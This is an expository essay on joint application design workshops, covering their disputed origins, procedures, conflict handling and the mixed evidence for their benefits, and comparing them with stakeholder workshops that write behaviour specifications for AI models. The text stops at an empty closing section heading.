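# Stakeholder workshops for specifying AI behaviour: what joint application design offers and where the comparison fails

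## What is joint application design, and what does it mean to specify an AI system's behaviour?

Joint application design (JAD) is a structured workshop in which the future users of a software system and their managers define or design it. A session typically lasts three to five days. A facilitator runs the process but is not supposed to supply the content, a scribe records what the group decides, and programmers then build the system from that record. The method spread through North American companies in the 1980s. Carmel, Whitaker and George (1992), in *Participatory Design versus Joint Application Design*, estimated that industry had by then held well over ten thousand meetings under the name JAD or a closely related one. JAD can also stand for "joint application development", often when the workshops run throughout a project and not only at its start.

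In a process that looks similar to joint application design, AI companies and researchers now ask outsiders, many without technical training, how an AI model should behave, and turn the answers into a text for engineers to work from. The similarity has limits, starting with what the participants know.

### The trouble with interviews

A software project starts from requirements, which are statements of what a system must do or what conditions it must meet, such as "The admission screen must record the patient's time of arrival." Before joint application design (JAD), systems analysts, who work out what a program has to do before anyone writes it, gathered requirements by interviewing users one at a time. Drawing out what people need, want or judge right, by interview or any other means, is called elicitation.

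The interviews could go on for months. The consultancy blog post *JAD Sessions Part 1 The Need*, from ArgonDigital, quotes Jane Wood and Denise Silver, who wrote a JAD manual, on how they usually go. A project leader meets the users separately, rewrites the notes in the leader's own terms, and then discovers that what Accounting asked for conflicts with what Sales wants. The leader calls Sales, but the right person is away until the next day, and by the time Sales answers, the person in Accounting is out. Once everybody agrees, the leader learns that more people should have been consulted and that their needs call for something entirely different. The users then either become reluctant to sign the specification or sign it readily and receive a system that has little to do with what they need.

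One problem here is that Accounting and Sales never hear each other, so a conflict between them stays hidden until the analyst compares the notes. Another is that the analyst translates what each of them said, and everyone can sign off without noticing a mistake in the translation. In *JAD Can Get Better*, Duggan and Thachenkary likewise present JAD as a response to interviews failing to produce enough understanding between users and developers.

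The consultant Gary Rush (1985), in *A FAST Way to Define System Requirements*, thought that the language gap also led to power struggles. Users wanted systems faster than the technical staff could deliver them, and the technical staff could use the users' need for those systems as leverage. Rush cited studies at ITT, IBM, TRW and Mitre indicating that companies spent as much as 40% of a system's cost on removing errors, and that roughly half of those errors (45% to 65%) dated from the design stage. With error costs this high, a company could justify taking a dozen people off their ordinary work for several days if that produced a better design.

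Interviewers could also do little about people's inexperience with computer screens. Rush recalled in *JAD* (2006) that most participants in the early workshops had never seen one or had seen only rudimentary ones. A clerk with so little experience could describe her work in detail and still have no idea how to answer a question about screen layout.

Carmel and colleagues describe the move away from interviews using a scale of user involvement from the researcher Enid Mumford. At the low end is consultative design, which includes the one-to-one interview. Technical staff make the decisions, and users only supply information. In representative design, elected or appointed users influence the decisions, and Carmel and colleagues place JAD here. At the high end is consensus design, in which users have responsibility for the system and take part continually. Carmel and colleagues place participatory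 design here, with some qualification. This is a Scandinavian tradition in which workers help design the systems they will use, partly to gain control over their work.

### Competing accounts of the origin

Most written histories credit two IBM employees, Chuck Morris and Tony Crawford. According to Carmel and colleagues, the first sessions were held at IBM's offices in Raleigh, North Carolina, to design a distribution system. IBM Canada then adapted and refined the method, which returned to the United States in the early 1980s. They cite Wood and Silver's book, an IBM training manual, an internal US government guide and a private conversation with someone at IBM. ArgonDigital also names both men and dates the method to 1977. In a student paper, *Joint Application Development (JAD)*, Rottmann credits only Morris, also in 1977, and writes that his purpose was to gather requirements for geographically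 distributed systems. Rush's 1985 article also refers to distributed systems. A distribution system is not the same as a distributed system, so one of these descriptions may well be a mistake that later writers copied.

Rush, who learned the method from Morris in Raleigh in May 1983, is the closest we have to a witness, but he gives different dates. In 1985 he wrote that IBM developed JAD in 1977. In *JAD* (1999), he wrote that Morris and Crawford developed it "from 1977 through 1980". By 2006 his account was that Morris devised it in Milwaukee in 1978 as a way to install COPICS, a manufacturing planning system that IBM was selling. His firm's page, Gary Rush Facilitation's *JAD*, gives 1979. These dates are consistent if Morris had the idea in 1977 or 1978 and Crawford helped him formalise it a year or two later. *Joint Application Design/Development* (Yatco, 1999), another student paper,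 draws on an article that Crawford co-wrote. It dates the origin only to the late 1970s and says that Morris and Crawford taught the method in Toronto in 1980.

In a rival account, Arnie Lind, a senior systems engineer at IBM Canada in Regina, Saskatchewan, invented JAD in 1974. Developers at the time spent months learning how a department worked before they wrote anything for it. Lind proposed teaching the people who did the work how to design an application instead. Carl Corcoran, a vice-president of IBM Canada, approved a pilot project. He and Lind chose the name JAD after Corcoran rejected "joint application logistics" because its initials were the same as Lind's. Lind is also said to have later trained both Crawford and Morris, which would reconcile this account with the other histories.

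The pilot was an emergency-room system for the government of Saskatchewan. Lind held a one-week seminar, mainly for nurses and administrators, with some application developers. The group produced a framework for the application, and programmers coded and installed it in less than a month, compared with an average of 18 months for conventional development. The staff supposedly took to the system at once because they had designed it themselves.

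Very little evidence supports this story, and its emergency-room figures are an anecdote that nobody should use to measure what JAD can do. The story circulates online without a reference to any report from the time, the name of the hospital, the size of the system or the projects behind the 18-month average. The figure of less than a month also leaves out the seminar and any preparation before it, and a small enough system might take a month to build under any method. Rush's histories do not mention Lind. They trace many of the roles in a JAD session to *How to Make Meetings Work*, which Michael Doyle and David Straus published in 1976, two years after Lind's pilot would have taken place. A different Canadian pilot is better documented. Gary Rush Facilitation places it at Canadian International Paper and cites an IBM periodical from March 1982.

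The claim for the New York Telephone Company has even less support. The claim is that the company's Systems Development Center developed the method in the mid-1970s under Dan Gielan, who then lectured about it widely. It has no citation, and neither Rush nor Carmel and colleagues repeat it.

It is conceivable that either Lind or Gielan came first, because other companies were developing similar methods in the same years. Rush reported in 1985 that Boeing Computer Services had adapted a technique from the design of the Boeing 747 into a workshop method called Consensus. One of its employees, Blair Burner, conceived another method, Wisdm, in the mid-1970s. The documents support the more modest claim that IBM employees in the United States and Canada developed a workshop called JAD in the late 1970s. The meaning of the name soon varied, and Rush recalled that anyone who asked at a dozen IBM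 offices would have heard a dozen definitions.

### Specifying how an AI model should behave

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer in ordinary language. Nobody writes its answers in advance, as a programmer writes the messages of an admissions system, so its developer has to describe the conduct they want in general terms. A behaviour specification is a written description of that conduct. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. A specification can also be short and serve a single product. For example, the specification for a chat assistant on a hospital's website might include the rule "If someone describes chest pain, tell them to call an ambulance before answering anything else."

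The developer can put such a rule into the instructions that the model receives at run time along with the user's message, or use it in training, the process that sets the numbers inside the model that its answers depend on. Testers can also use the rule in evaluation, where they compare the model's answers with it to measure how often the model follows it. Evaluation does not itself change the model.

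The rule about chest pain is a norm, meaning a statement of how an AI system ought to behave in a given kind of situation. It differs from the requirement about the time of arrival in a way that matters for any workshop. The hospital knows why it wants arrival times and can settle the matter internally, and a tester can check the screen for the time. The norm concerns how to treat a stranger who had no part in writing it, and people who understand the system perfectly well could still disagree about it. A doctor might object that the rule will send people with heartburn to the emergency room, and a patient might object to an assistant that will not answer the question first.

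Applying the norm also takes judgement. If a user writes about tightness in the chest after a heavy meal, two careful readers of the norm could disagree about what it requires. This example is a scenario, a concrete situation or conversation that people can use to discuss or test a norm.

Norms and requirements overlap. Once the hospital adopts the chest-pain rule and tells its engineers that the assistant must follow it, the norm becomes a requirement too. Ordinary software requirements also often include norms. For example, a rule about which staff may open a patient's record is partly a judgement about privacy.

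### Who the participants are

A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system, is affected by it or is responsible for it. In a hospital, that includes managers and patients' families as well as the person using the system. It helps to distinguish stakeholders by what they know.

A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field in which a system is used, though not necessarily of AI. For the hospital's assistant, this could be a cardiologist, who may never use it. A user is anyone who uses the system, such as a patient at home with chest pain, who may know nothing about medicine. A lay participant is someone consulted as a member of the public, with no special knowledge of AI or the subject under discussion. An example is someone who answers a survey about how medical chatbots should handle emergencies.

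In JAD, users and domain experts are mostly the same people. Carmel and colleagues define users broadly, as anyone who will use a system or be affected by it, but add that the most knowledgeable should attend. One rule of thumb they report is to choose the people the organisation can least spare from its daily operations. Yatco describes the participants as experts in their field who can make decisions about their work. The nurses in the Saskatchewan story could not program, but they fit that description because nobody in the room knew more about admitting a patient.

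### The comparison

Both methods ask non-specialists to define a system that specialists will build. A participant in an AI workshop leaves the training of the model to engineers, just as a nurse in a JAD session leaves the code to programmers. The sponsor is the person or organisation that commissions the workshop and has authority to adopt its result. Sponsors hope that the group's text will describe what people want better than the technical staff could guess it.

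However, the term "non-specialist" covers two kinds of participant. The JAD participant lacks knowledge of computers but is an expert in the work the computer will support. A therapist who helps write rules for a mental-health chatbot is in much the same position. A lay participant who considers how a model should talk about politics or religion has a different claim to a say, based on being a citizen or a possible user rather than on knowing the subject better than the engineers do.

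Many questions about how an AI model should behave are also poorly defined and controversial. Rush advised companies in 1985 to try their first workshop on an application whose underlying business was "well defined and not controversial". That advice applied only to first attempts, and Rottmann counts projects that cut across departments or have a troubled history among the good candidates for JAD once a company has some practice. But Rottmann has the executive sponsor break ties when participants cannot agree. An AI company can also break a tie over its own model, though people outside the company may continue to dispute the norm.

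## How does a JAD workshop turn users' needs into a design within days?

A JAD workshop can be short because much of the work happens before it starts. Most descriptions of the method follow the five stages used by Wood and Silver in *Joint Application Development, 2nd Edition*: project definition, research, preparation, the session, and the final document. As Yatco points out, the first three come before the session. They commonly take one to three weeks. After the session, somebody still has to settle the leftover questions and get the document approved.

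Large systems also need more than one workshop. In 1985 Rush wrote that JAD and similar methods needed anywhere from one three-day workshop to more than 30 workshops before programmers could take over. "Within days" fairly describes one well-prepared session on a limited part of a system.

Suppose a hospital wants to replace the screen on which staff register patients arriving at the emergency department. The nurses want fewer mandatory fields, the boxes they have to fill in before they can save a record. One of these is the insurance policy number, so when a patient is unconscious they type 999 and move on. The billing clerks then have to phone patients weeks later to find out who is paying, so they want more mandatory fields.

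### Project definition

The first step in JAD is to find a sponsor, usually an executive, who is senior enough to take people off their normal work for several days. At the hospital, the chief operating officer would be a good choice because nursing and billing both report to her. The head of nursing would be a poor choice because she could not make a decision that the billing department had to accept, and the billing clerks might assume they had lost before the workshop began.

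The facilitator then meets the managers who asked for the system. According to ArgonDigital, these meetings produce a first set of basic requirements and lists of assumptions and open questions. IBM's original version had a separate workshop for this stage, called JAD-Plan. Rush recalls that more managers than clerical staff attended it, and that they discussed how the work was done at the time, what was wrong with it and what they wanted to do about it.

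The main product of this stage is a briefing document, which IBM called "The Management Perspective". It set out the workshop's purpose, scope, objectives and constraints, and the sponsor had to agree to it before the participants received it. Later versions were typically eight to twelve pages long, and the participants went through them together in a two-to-four-hour meeting a few days before the workshop.

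In the hospital's briefing document, the facilitator limits the workshop to what happens between a patient's arrival at the emergency department and their departure. She leaves out the billing program, which the hospital bought two years ago and does not intend to replace. She also lists the constraint that every record needs a patient number, because the billing program cannot accept a record without one. The clerks now know that they will not be redesigning invoices, and the nurses know there is no point arguing about the patient number.

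### Research and preparation

JAD still uses interviews. ArgonDigital describes a research stage in which the organisers meet the actual users, map how they work and collect design material, much as analysts did before JAD. In *Front-end loading with facilitated joint application development techniques*, Viali (2000) has the facilitator interview every participant before the workshop. But the interviewer no longer has to reconcile the answers alone, because they are brought to the workshop, where the people who gave them can correct them.

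At the hospital, the facilitator watches a night shift, collects the old paper forms and counts the records with 999 in the policy box. One record in six has it, though the nurses had thought this hardly ever happened and the clerks had thought it happened most of the time.

She then works with the project manager, who is responsible for getting the system built, on a preliminary design. ArgonDigital calls this a working document, a set of proposed requirements for the group to discuss. Some practitioners call it a straw man, because it is meant to give people something to attack. People may find it easier to say what is wrong with a proposed screen than to describe a good one from scratch.

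The hospital's draft screen combines the two departments' wish lists and has 14 mandatory fields. Nobody will like it, but they can all point to the fields they object to. The risk is that a draft also influences what people think to ask for, and Rush concedes that the early session leaders, who did this analysis themselves, were "not completely neutral".

The facilitator also plans the session in detail. IBM supplied a manual with a list of specific questions and a script that the session leader could read aloud if necessary. Viali recommends a room away from the workplace with a U-shaped table, so participants can see one another and the facilitator can walk up to anyone who starts a side conversation.

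### Who does what in the session

The sponsor opens the workshop, explains why it matters and usually leaves. She may come back for the end, and she should be reachable in between in case the group needs a decision only she can make.

The facilitator controls the agenda and decides when a discussion has gone on long enough. In *Supporting Joint Application Development (JAD) with Electronic Meeting Systems*, Carmel, George and Nunamaker (1992) observed eleven sessions at six organisations. Five were conventional, and in the other six, participants also typed comments into meeting software. In the four conventional sessions with complete data, the facilitators accounted for 31% to 66% of the session time.

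The same field study offers limited evidence of what happens when the facilitator steps back. Three of the software sessions ranged from informal to chaotic, and participants left their screens to eat at the buffet, listen to rock music or debate politics outdoors. On average, the conventional groups spent 83% of their time on work, compared with 60% for the software groups. Carmel and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitator's absence is only one possible explanation, because the software groups were also larger and had different tasks.

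The users supply the content and, according to Rottmann, make up 65% to 75% of the group. Rush says a workshop on the details of screens and reports usually has at most 12 participants. At the hospital, the users might be five nurses, three billing clerks and a supervisor from each department.

Rottmann lets the scribe interrupt to clarify a point but advises against having the facilitator also act as scribe, because this can badly slow the session. In Viali's version, the scribe also prints copies of the record during the workshop, so a nurse who thinks she agreed to something else can object the same day.

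Practitioners disagree about what role technical staff should play. In their comparison of JAD with participatory design, Carmel and colleagues report that programmers and analysts were at most silent observers in the traditional IBM approach, because they might intimidate the users or reject good ideas. But Rush lists programmers and analysts among the participants in IBM's original workshops. In Rottmann's account, they advise on what is technically possible and affordable and help turn the users' ideas into models, but don't push the group towards a decision.

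Some role like this seems sensible. If nobody can tell the group that an idea is impossible, it may spend an afternoon designing something the programmers will have to throw away. People who come only to learn about the work or the method are observers, who sit at the back and save their comments for the breaks.

### From steps in the work to a screen

A room of ten people will find it hard to decide what a new screen should look like, so JAD breaks the question up by following the work. The original agenda had eight phases: planning, receiving, tracking, assigning, processing, recording, sending on and evaluating the work. The group designed the activity, data and screens for each phase before moving to the next.

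Rush gives four questions for a facilitator to ask at each step. What are you doing at this point? What information do you need to do it? What should happen to that information? How do you want to see it? The facilitator asks them in the language of the business, and users can answer most of them from daily experience. A triage nurse, who decides which patients need treatment first, can say that she needs to know why patients have come and whether they have any allergies, that the doctor needs the same information, and that the allergies should be at the top of the screen.

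Each exercise uses the results of the one before. Viali describes a group that begins by brainstorming the functions a system might have. It then ranks them, removes duplicates and works out what information goes into and comes out of each one, before drawing diagrams of how the information moves. At the hospital, the group first lists the steps between arrival and departure, then writes down the information staff need at each step, and finally marks up the draft screen. Two small teams, each including nurses and clerks, can work on different steps at the same time and bring their results back to the whole group.

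The results go up on the walls on flip-chart pages, which may cover most of the room by the end of a session. Anyone can check on the third day what the group decided on the first. Some facilitators encourage users to walk around and fill in the charts, while traditional ones do the writing themselves.

The length of a workshop depends on the level of detail. Design sessions usually take three to five days, and according to Carmel and colleagues, early sessions on objectives and scope take perhaps one or two. In the field study, none of the five conventional sessions lasted more than a day, while the longest software session took ten half-days.

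### What happens when the users disagree

JAD has a semi-formal procedure for handling conflicts. In their field study, Carmel and colleagues define conflict broadly, to include both two people using the same word differently and a political fight between departments. The procedure typically has six stages, shown here with the dispute over mandatory fields.

1. **Create openness.** The facilitator sets up an atmosphere in which conflicting views and interests can come out. At the hospital, she asks a nurse and a clerk to register the same imaginary unconscious patient on the draft screen. The clerk gets stuck at the policy number.
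2. **Identify the conflict.** The facilitator puts it as a question that both sides accept: "What must staff enter before they can save a record?"
3. **Document it.** The scribe writes down the question and the reasons on each side. The nurses cannot delay treatment to look for an insurance card. The clerks find it much harder to get the number once the patient has gone home.
4. **Discuss alternatives.** The group considers making the policy number optional, putting a clerk in the emergency department at night, and splitting registration into two steps.
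5. **Resolve it.** The group can use consensus, a vote, a strategy for getting past an impasse, or a decision by an executive.
6. **Record the resolution.** The scribe writes down what the group or the executive decided.

The nurses and clerks agree that staff will be able to open a record with only the medical essentials and will add the insurance details before they close the visit. They still disagree about what should happen if the details are missing when the patient is ready to leave, because the clerks want the patient to wait and the nurses need the bed.

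To settle this, the facilitator telephones the chief operating officer rather than holding a vote, which the nurses would win only because the hospital invited more nurses than clerks. The officer decides that missing insurance details must never hold up a discharge, but that staff must select a reason for the gap, and that the clerks will get a list of these cases every morning.

Groups are better off choosing such methods before they need them, because once people know who would win a vote, they are likely to judge voting by its result. Rottmann suggests agreeing on a time limit for disagreements. BRCommunity's *Eliciting Business Rules in Workshops (Part 1)*, which describes a modern variant of JAD, has participants agree in advance how they will make decisions.

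Carmel and colleagues consider the fifth stage the most critical. The conventional sessions they observed all reached at least some resolution. Participants in two of the software sessions settled almost nothing, so the principal analysts had to find and resolve the differences in the text afterwards. This put the analysts in roughly the same position as with one-to-one interviews. The problem seems to have been avoidable, since participants in two sessions at a military organisation used the software and took specific steps to document and resolve their conflicts.

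### Open issues

Workshop participants can't answer every question that comes up. On the second day at the hospital, for example, a clerk asks whether insurers will accept a policy number that staff enter after treatment has started. Nobody there knows, and the two-step design could depend on the answer.

JAD groups put such a question on a list of open issues and carry on. Rottmann wants every issue to have a named owner and a deadline. In Viali's version, the facilitator goes through the list at the end of the workshop and assigns each item to the most suitable participant. That person has to find the answer, or get others to find it, before the next session, which can then begin with the answers. A three-day workshop typically leaves about 20 open issues, most of them about the business rather than the technology.

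The hospital's billing supervisor agrees to call the three largest insurers by Friday. In the meantime, the scribe adds "Insurers accept late policy numbers" to the list of assumptions, and the group designs the rest of the screen.

Leaving an issue on the list works well if the rest of the design does not depend on how it is resolved. If the insurers refuse late numbers, the group will have to reopen the two-step design, but it can keep its work on allergies and arrival times. A group that put its most basic disagreement on the list would save no time, because everything it designed afterwards might be wrong. Tired participants may be tempted to do this on the last afternoon. According to Duggan and Thachenkary, the effects of time pressure include groups settling on solutions before they have finished diagnosing the problem, and committing their organisation to targets it cannot meet.

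### The signed requirement

Before the participants go home, they review a complete copy of the scribe's record. Viali considers this step fundamental because it is the last chance, while everyone is still together, to find out that people have understood a decision differently. Afterwards, the organisers may edit the text for publication but may not change its content. ArgonDigital's *JAD Sessions Part 2* makes both the facilitator and the scribe responsible for writing the final version.

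The participants then receive the final document and review it in one or more meetings. Rottmann treats their signature and the sponsor's approval as separate steps. The team must first agree that the document contains everything within the project's scope. It then presents the design to the sponsor, demonstrating a prototype if there is one, and the sponsor decides whether the project can go ahead.

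By then, the billing supervisor has heard from the insurers that they accept late policy numbers, so the assumption can come off the list. The hospital's requirement reads:

> The system must let staff open an admission record once they have entered the arrival time, the main complaint, and either the patient's allergies or "not known". It must assign a patient number when they open the record. Before staff close the visit, they must enter the insurer and policy number or select a reason why these are missing. Every morning, the system must send billing a list of visits with missing insurance details.

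The two supervisors sign the text above, and the chief operating officer approves it. A programmer can build a screen from it, and a tester can check the screen against each sentence. When the workshop started, one department complained about too many boxes and the other about too many 999s. The clerks did not get a mandatory policy number at registration, but they will no longer have to guess which numbers are real.

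### The conditions that make speed possible

A workshop on another subject, such as the behaviour of an AI model, could easily copy JAD's stages and roles, but the speed also depends on some features of the setting that are harder to copy.

One is that the system has a clear scope. The admissions screen has a first step and a last step, and the group can tell when it has covered everything in between. For a first project, Rush recommended a system that would take no more than 12 to 18 months to develop and mainly processed transactions, such as orders or admissions. He had trouble himself when he used the original JAD agenda for a system meant to help managers make decisions. The workshop went well only after he worked out an agenda suited to that kind of system.

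The users also have to know the work. A triage nurse in the room can tell the facilitator within a minute what a nurse needs at triage. Carmel and colleagues had seen numerous sessions to which organisations sent middle managers and supervisors who could not specify everyday details such as the fields on a form. Each of those details becomes another open issue, and someone then has to ask the people who should have been there.

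Having the same employer also helps the participants. The hospital can pay nurses and clerks to spend three days in a room together, and both groups will have to use the screen afterwards. They have different interests, but neither group wants the hospital to treat patients badly or go unpaid. This gives them a reason to look for something like the two-step design, and makes it hard for either side to walk out.

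Finally, someone has the right to decide. Viali wants participants to have the power to make all the necessary decisions during the session, and the sponsor, here the chief operating officer, can settle what they cannot. She may not have to do this often. Nurses and clerks who know that she will otherwise decide for them have a reason to find an answer they both prefer to whatever she might choose. When they fail to agree, as they did over discharges, she can settle the question by telephone and the group can go back to the screen.

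## Did JAD deliver the speed and quality its advocates claimed?

JAD's advocates claimed several benefits that do not always occur together. At the hospital, the group might finish its requirements sooner than an analyst who interviewed everyone. The requirements might contain fewer mistakes, and the nurses and clerks might be more willing to accept them. The finished screen might also work better, so that fewer records have 999 in the policy box. But a group can quickly write a requirement that everyone signs but turns out to be wrong, and programmers can build a bad screen from a good requirement.

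Workshops probably produce requirements sooner than interviews, though nobody seems to have measured the difference well. A little evidence suggests that the requirements are also better. Users and designers disagree about whether JAD makes users more willing to accept a design. The argument that JAD leads to better systems relies mostly on research about user participation in general.

### The industry figures

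Carmel and colleagues collected the figures that were circulating by 1992. Some came from Boeing Computer Services, which was selling its own workshop method, Consensus. Others came from Wood and Silver's manual, the periodical *EDP Analyzer*, an internal guide by the US government's Federal Acquisition Support Center, a book on software measurement by Capers Jones, and Guide International, an association of IBM customers.

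| Claimed benefit | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 80% saved | Boeing |
| Time | 30–40% saved in design, 20–30% in implementation | Federal Acquisition Support Center |
| Time | 15% shorter development cycle | Guide International |
| Time | 2.5 hours per function point, against 8 with traditional methods | *EDP Analyzer* |
| Cost | 50% lower | Boeing |
| Cost | $0.5 million avoided on a project at Texas Instruments | Wood and Silver |
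| Errors | 50% of requirements defects and 25% of design defects removed | Jones |
| Users' opinions | 99% would do it again, and 94% said they understood the system better | Guide International |

A function point is a unit for measuring how much a program does for its users, which makes it possible to compare programs of different sizes.

Carmel and colleagues warn that nobody could verify most of these findings because the methods behind them were unavailable. They thought some of the numbers looked like estimates that advocates had made afterwards. The largest saving, 80%, comes from Boeing's marketing literature.

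The reported savings, which range from 15% to 80%, measure different things, so even if every figure were accurate, the true saving could fall outside that range. The 15% refers to the whole development cycle, while Boeing's figure is described only as "time savings". The figures in hours per function point imply a saving of about 69%, but it is unclear which work the hours include.

Jones also estimated that repairing a defect during the JAD phase takes 10% of the effort of repairing it during system testing. This is a good reason to look for mistakes early, but it would apply equally to interviews that caught them just as early.

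The users' opinions are encouraging but hard to interpret. Guide International reported that all users thought the system would be at least "good", which seems to be a prediction about a system they had not yet used. Almost all (99%) would take part again, which suggests that they liked the workshops but is weak evidence of speed. The same publication gives the smallest time saving in the table.

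### What companies called JAD

Davidson (1993) noted in *An Exploratory Study of Joint Application Design (JAD) in Information Systems Delivery* that nobody had yet systematically evaluated how organisations used JAD or what they gained from it. In her fieldwork at three sites, she found that participants commonly changed the method in ways that reinforced the organisation's existing process for developing systems. This limited their chances of getting the large benefits that people usually attribute to JAD.

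Davidson considered two theories that could help explain this. According to institutional theory, people may keep established practices because everyone regards them as the normal way to work. Under mutual adaptation theory, a new method and the organisation that adopts it change each other, so some alteration is normal and may even be useful. Rush's new agenda for systems that help managers make decisions was also an alteration.

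Other changes defeat the purpose of the workshop. For *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development*, Keil and Carmel (1995) interviewed managers at 17 companies about 31 projects. At a large computer company, systems analysts visited the users and then attended the JAD sessions in the users' place. The project manager said he would rather have gone directly to the users. The users could not correct the analysts on the spot if they misstated what the users needed, and allowing such corrections was one of the main reasons for holding a workshop.

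Management at a manufacturer of electrical products let the developers gather requirements only from supervisors. The company was secretly closing shipping facilities and moving their work to one distribution centre, so some of the most knowledgeable workers were about to lose their jobs. The developers held facilitated meetings, but the project was among the less successful in the study, and the manager said that the system "was shoved down their throats".

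If organisations usually alter JAD to fit their habits, a company that adopts it will probably get an altered version. In that case, the results from these two companies are evidence of what to expect, even though an advocate could reasonably reply that neither really used JAD. It would be unfair to compare interviews as companies conduct them with workshops as the manuals describe them.

Davidson returned to the question in 1999 in *Joint application design (JAD) in practice*. Duggan and Thachenkary cite that article for the observation that many organisations have made their own versions of JAD, for a link between successful JAD and lower development costs, and for the finding that even excellent facilitators cannot always overcome group problems.

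### Faster requirements

Duggan and Thachenkary report that JAD cuts the time needed to specify requirements from months to weeks. This is plausible because a workshop avoids telephone calls between departments such as Accounting and Sales.

The evidence for the size of the effect is weaker. One of the two studies that Duggan and Thachenkary cite for it examined groups that used meeting software to model business processes, not ordinary workshops with flip charts. Some practitioners also conceded to Carmel and colleagues that JAD increases overall design time, although proponents typically claimed that it shortens both design and implementation.

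These reports may be consistent. A group can write its requirements in less time and still spend longer on design as a whole, for example because the users ask for details that an analyst would have left to the programmers. The extra time could be worth it if the programmers then have less to redo.

Whether JAD is faster also depends on whether we count calendar time or hours of work. Suppose the hospital sends ten users to a three-day workshop. That takes 30 working days of their time, not counting the facilitator, the scribe or the preparation. Interviewing the same ten people for two hours each would take less than three working days of their time, though the analyst might need two months to see them all and reconcile their answers. The workshop would finish much sooner but use more than ten times as much of the users' time.

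Research on user participation in general is also inconclusive about whole projects. Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013), in *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, gathered correlations from 86 studies. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive values mean that more participation went with better results, the correlations of participation and related features of the development process with finishing on time and within budget ranged from −0.47 to 0.51. More participation went with considerably more trouble with time and money in at least one study and considerably less in another.

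Some of this variation may come from the number of people and interests involved. *User Participation in Contemporary IS Development* (McLeod, MacDonell and Doolin, 2007) lists longer and more expensive projects among the potential drawbacks of participation, especially when there are many users or several groups that want different things. JAD limits the problem of many users by keeping the group small, but it cannot do much about conflicting interests.

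### Better requirements

A fair test of quality would give similar projects to workshops and to interviewers, then have people judge the requirements without knowing which method produced them. *An investigation of facilitator‐assisted and CONOPS‐based requirements elicitation methods* (Gambhir, 2001) came close to this, but it compared groups with and without a facilitator.

Gambhir randomly divided 24 people into four groups and asked each group to write a set of requirements, with a priority and a reason for each one. The groups differed in whether they had a technical facilitator and whether they wrote freely or worked from a matrix describing how people would use the system. An independent panel rated the results.

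The panel rated quality significantly higher when a group had a facilitator, and participants also reported better communication. The facilitator and the matrix each improved the scope of the requirements when used alone, but scope got worse when a group had both. Gambhir attributes this to lack of time, which is plausible because using both aids in a short session can leave less time for writing requirements.

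The independent panel makes this better evidence than a survey of people who have just spent days in a workshop. But with only four groups, one unusually good or bad group could have changed the result a lot. The experiment supports the claim that a facilitator helps a group write requirements, but it did not include one-to-one interviews, so it can't show whether such a group would do better than a skilled interviewer.

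The other evidence is mainly Jones's estimate that JAD removes half of the defects in requirements, and a report that a project at CNA, an insurance company, ended up with 25% more function points. Carmel and colleagues list the CNA figure as a gain in completeness. It may be one, but a group that asks for everything its members can think of will also produce more function points, which adds development work.

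### User acceptance

*An examination of designer and user perceptions of JAD* (Purvis and Sambamurthy, 1997) offers the most direct comparison of JAD with ordinary practice. It surveyed 94 pairs of one designer and one user, from 57 projects that had used either JAD or traditional design. Both members of each pair judged how well users and designers had interacted, how effectively the project had managed consensus, and how far users accepted the design specifications.

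The designers rated JAD as superior on all three. The users rated it as superior only on their interactions with designers.

Designers and users disagreed about whether users accepted the design, which users should know better than anyone. The designers may have mistaken agreement in the room, or a signature at the end, for stronger support than there was. For example, the billing supervisor at the hospital could sign the requirement because she didn't expect to get a better one, and still think that staff should have to enter the policy number at registration.

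This result counts against using the developers' enthusiasm as evidence of what users think. JAD may still affect acceptance, since the study could have missed a small effect and projects that chose JAD may have been more contentious to begin with.

Research on user participation in general is more favourable. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and found that participation was "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". It affected users' attitudes and behaviour more than it affected productivity. In the studies that Abelein and colleagues reviewed, user satisfaction was by far the most common measure of success, and nearly all of the significant correlations with it were positive.

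So participation in some form probably makes users somewhat more favourable towards a system. McLeod and colleagues note a suggestion in the literature that asking users for ideas and then ignoring them could be worse than never asking. But they also cite a survey of large US organisations that found no harmful effects of participation, even in projects that had little need for it.

### A better finished system

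Many people in the field assumed that participation improves systems. Butler and Fitzgerald's *A Case Study of User Participation in the Information Systems Development Process* reports the criticism that this belief had no grounding in theory and no support from data. Early reviews support the criticism about data. *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2014) reports that Ives and Olson reviewed 22 studies up to 1981 and found a positive effect in only 36% of them. Cavaye's review of 19 later studies found a positive effect in 37%.

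Later reviews are more positive. Bano and Zowghi examined 87 studies from 1980 to 2012. Their abstract lists 52 as positive, 12 as negative and 23 as uncertain, while the body of the paper gives 59, 7 and 21. On either count, most of the studies (60% or 68%) support participation. Neither count shows how large the benefit is, because a study that finds a small improvement counts as much as one that finds a large one.

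Abelein and colleagues report a more impressive figure. Of 133 links between participation or involvement and some measure of success, 92% were positive. But they included only statistically significant correlations, so a study that found no clear relationship would not have lowered the percentage. The figure means that when researchers found a clear relationship, it was usually positive, not that participation helps in 92% of projects.

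The results for system quality still provide some evidence that involving users helps. All the significant correlations were positive, ranging from 0.12 to 0.61. However, some studies measured quality by asking people for their perceptions, and people who helped design a system may judge it generously. It may also be easier to keep users involved when a project is going well, which would explain part of the correlation.

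The most favourable result for JAD-style workshops comes from Keil and Carmel. Managers rated facilitated teams at 5.0 out of 5 for helping to improve the software, compared with 3.5 for interviews. But the 5.0 is an average over four projects, all of which the managers had picked as relatively successful. Keil and Carmel left the less successful projects out of the average because managers tended to mark down any technique they associated with a failure. This avoided one bias but also excluded failures like the one at the electrical manufacturer. The more successful projects in the study also used an average of 5.4 ways of communicating with users, against 3.2 for the less successful ones, so it is hard to credit any one of them.

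It is also uncertain how much of the general research applies to JAD. Companies mostly used JAD at the requirements stage, whereas the studies of participation include users who tested systems or had continuing roles in a project. Abelein and colleagues count leading the project team, estimating costs and requesting funds as participation. Leading a project gives a nurse much more influence than attending a three-day workshop.

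A study that Bano and Zowghi reviewed casts some doubt on Rush's recommendation of what kind of system to choose for a first workshop. It found that greater involvement did not make users of transaction-processing systems more satisfied, and concluded that the traditional approach, in which analysts consult users to determine requirements, was sufficient for such systems. The hospital's admissions screen is one such system. A workshop could still be the quickest way to settle the dispute between the nurses and the clerks, but they might be just as happy with a screen that a good analyst designed after talking to both.

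## How have small workshops been used to write rules for AI models?

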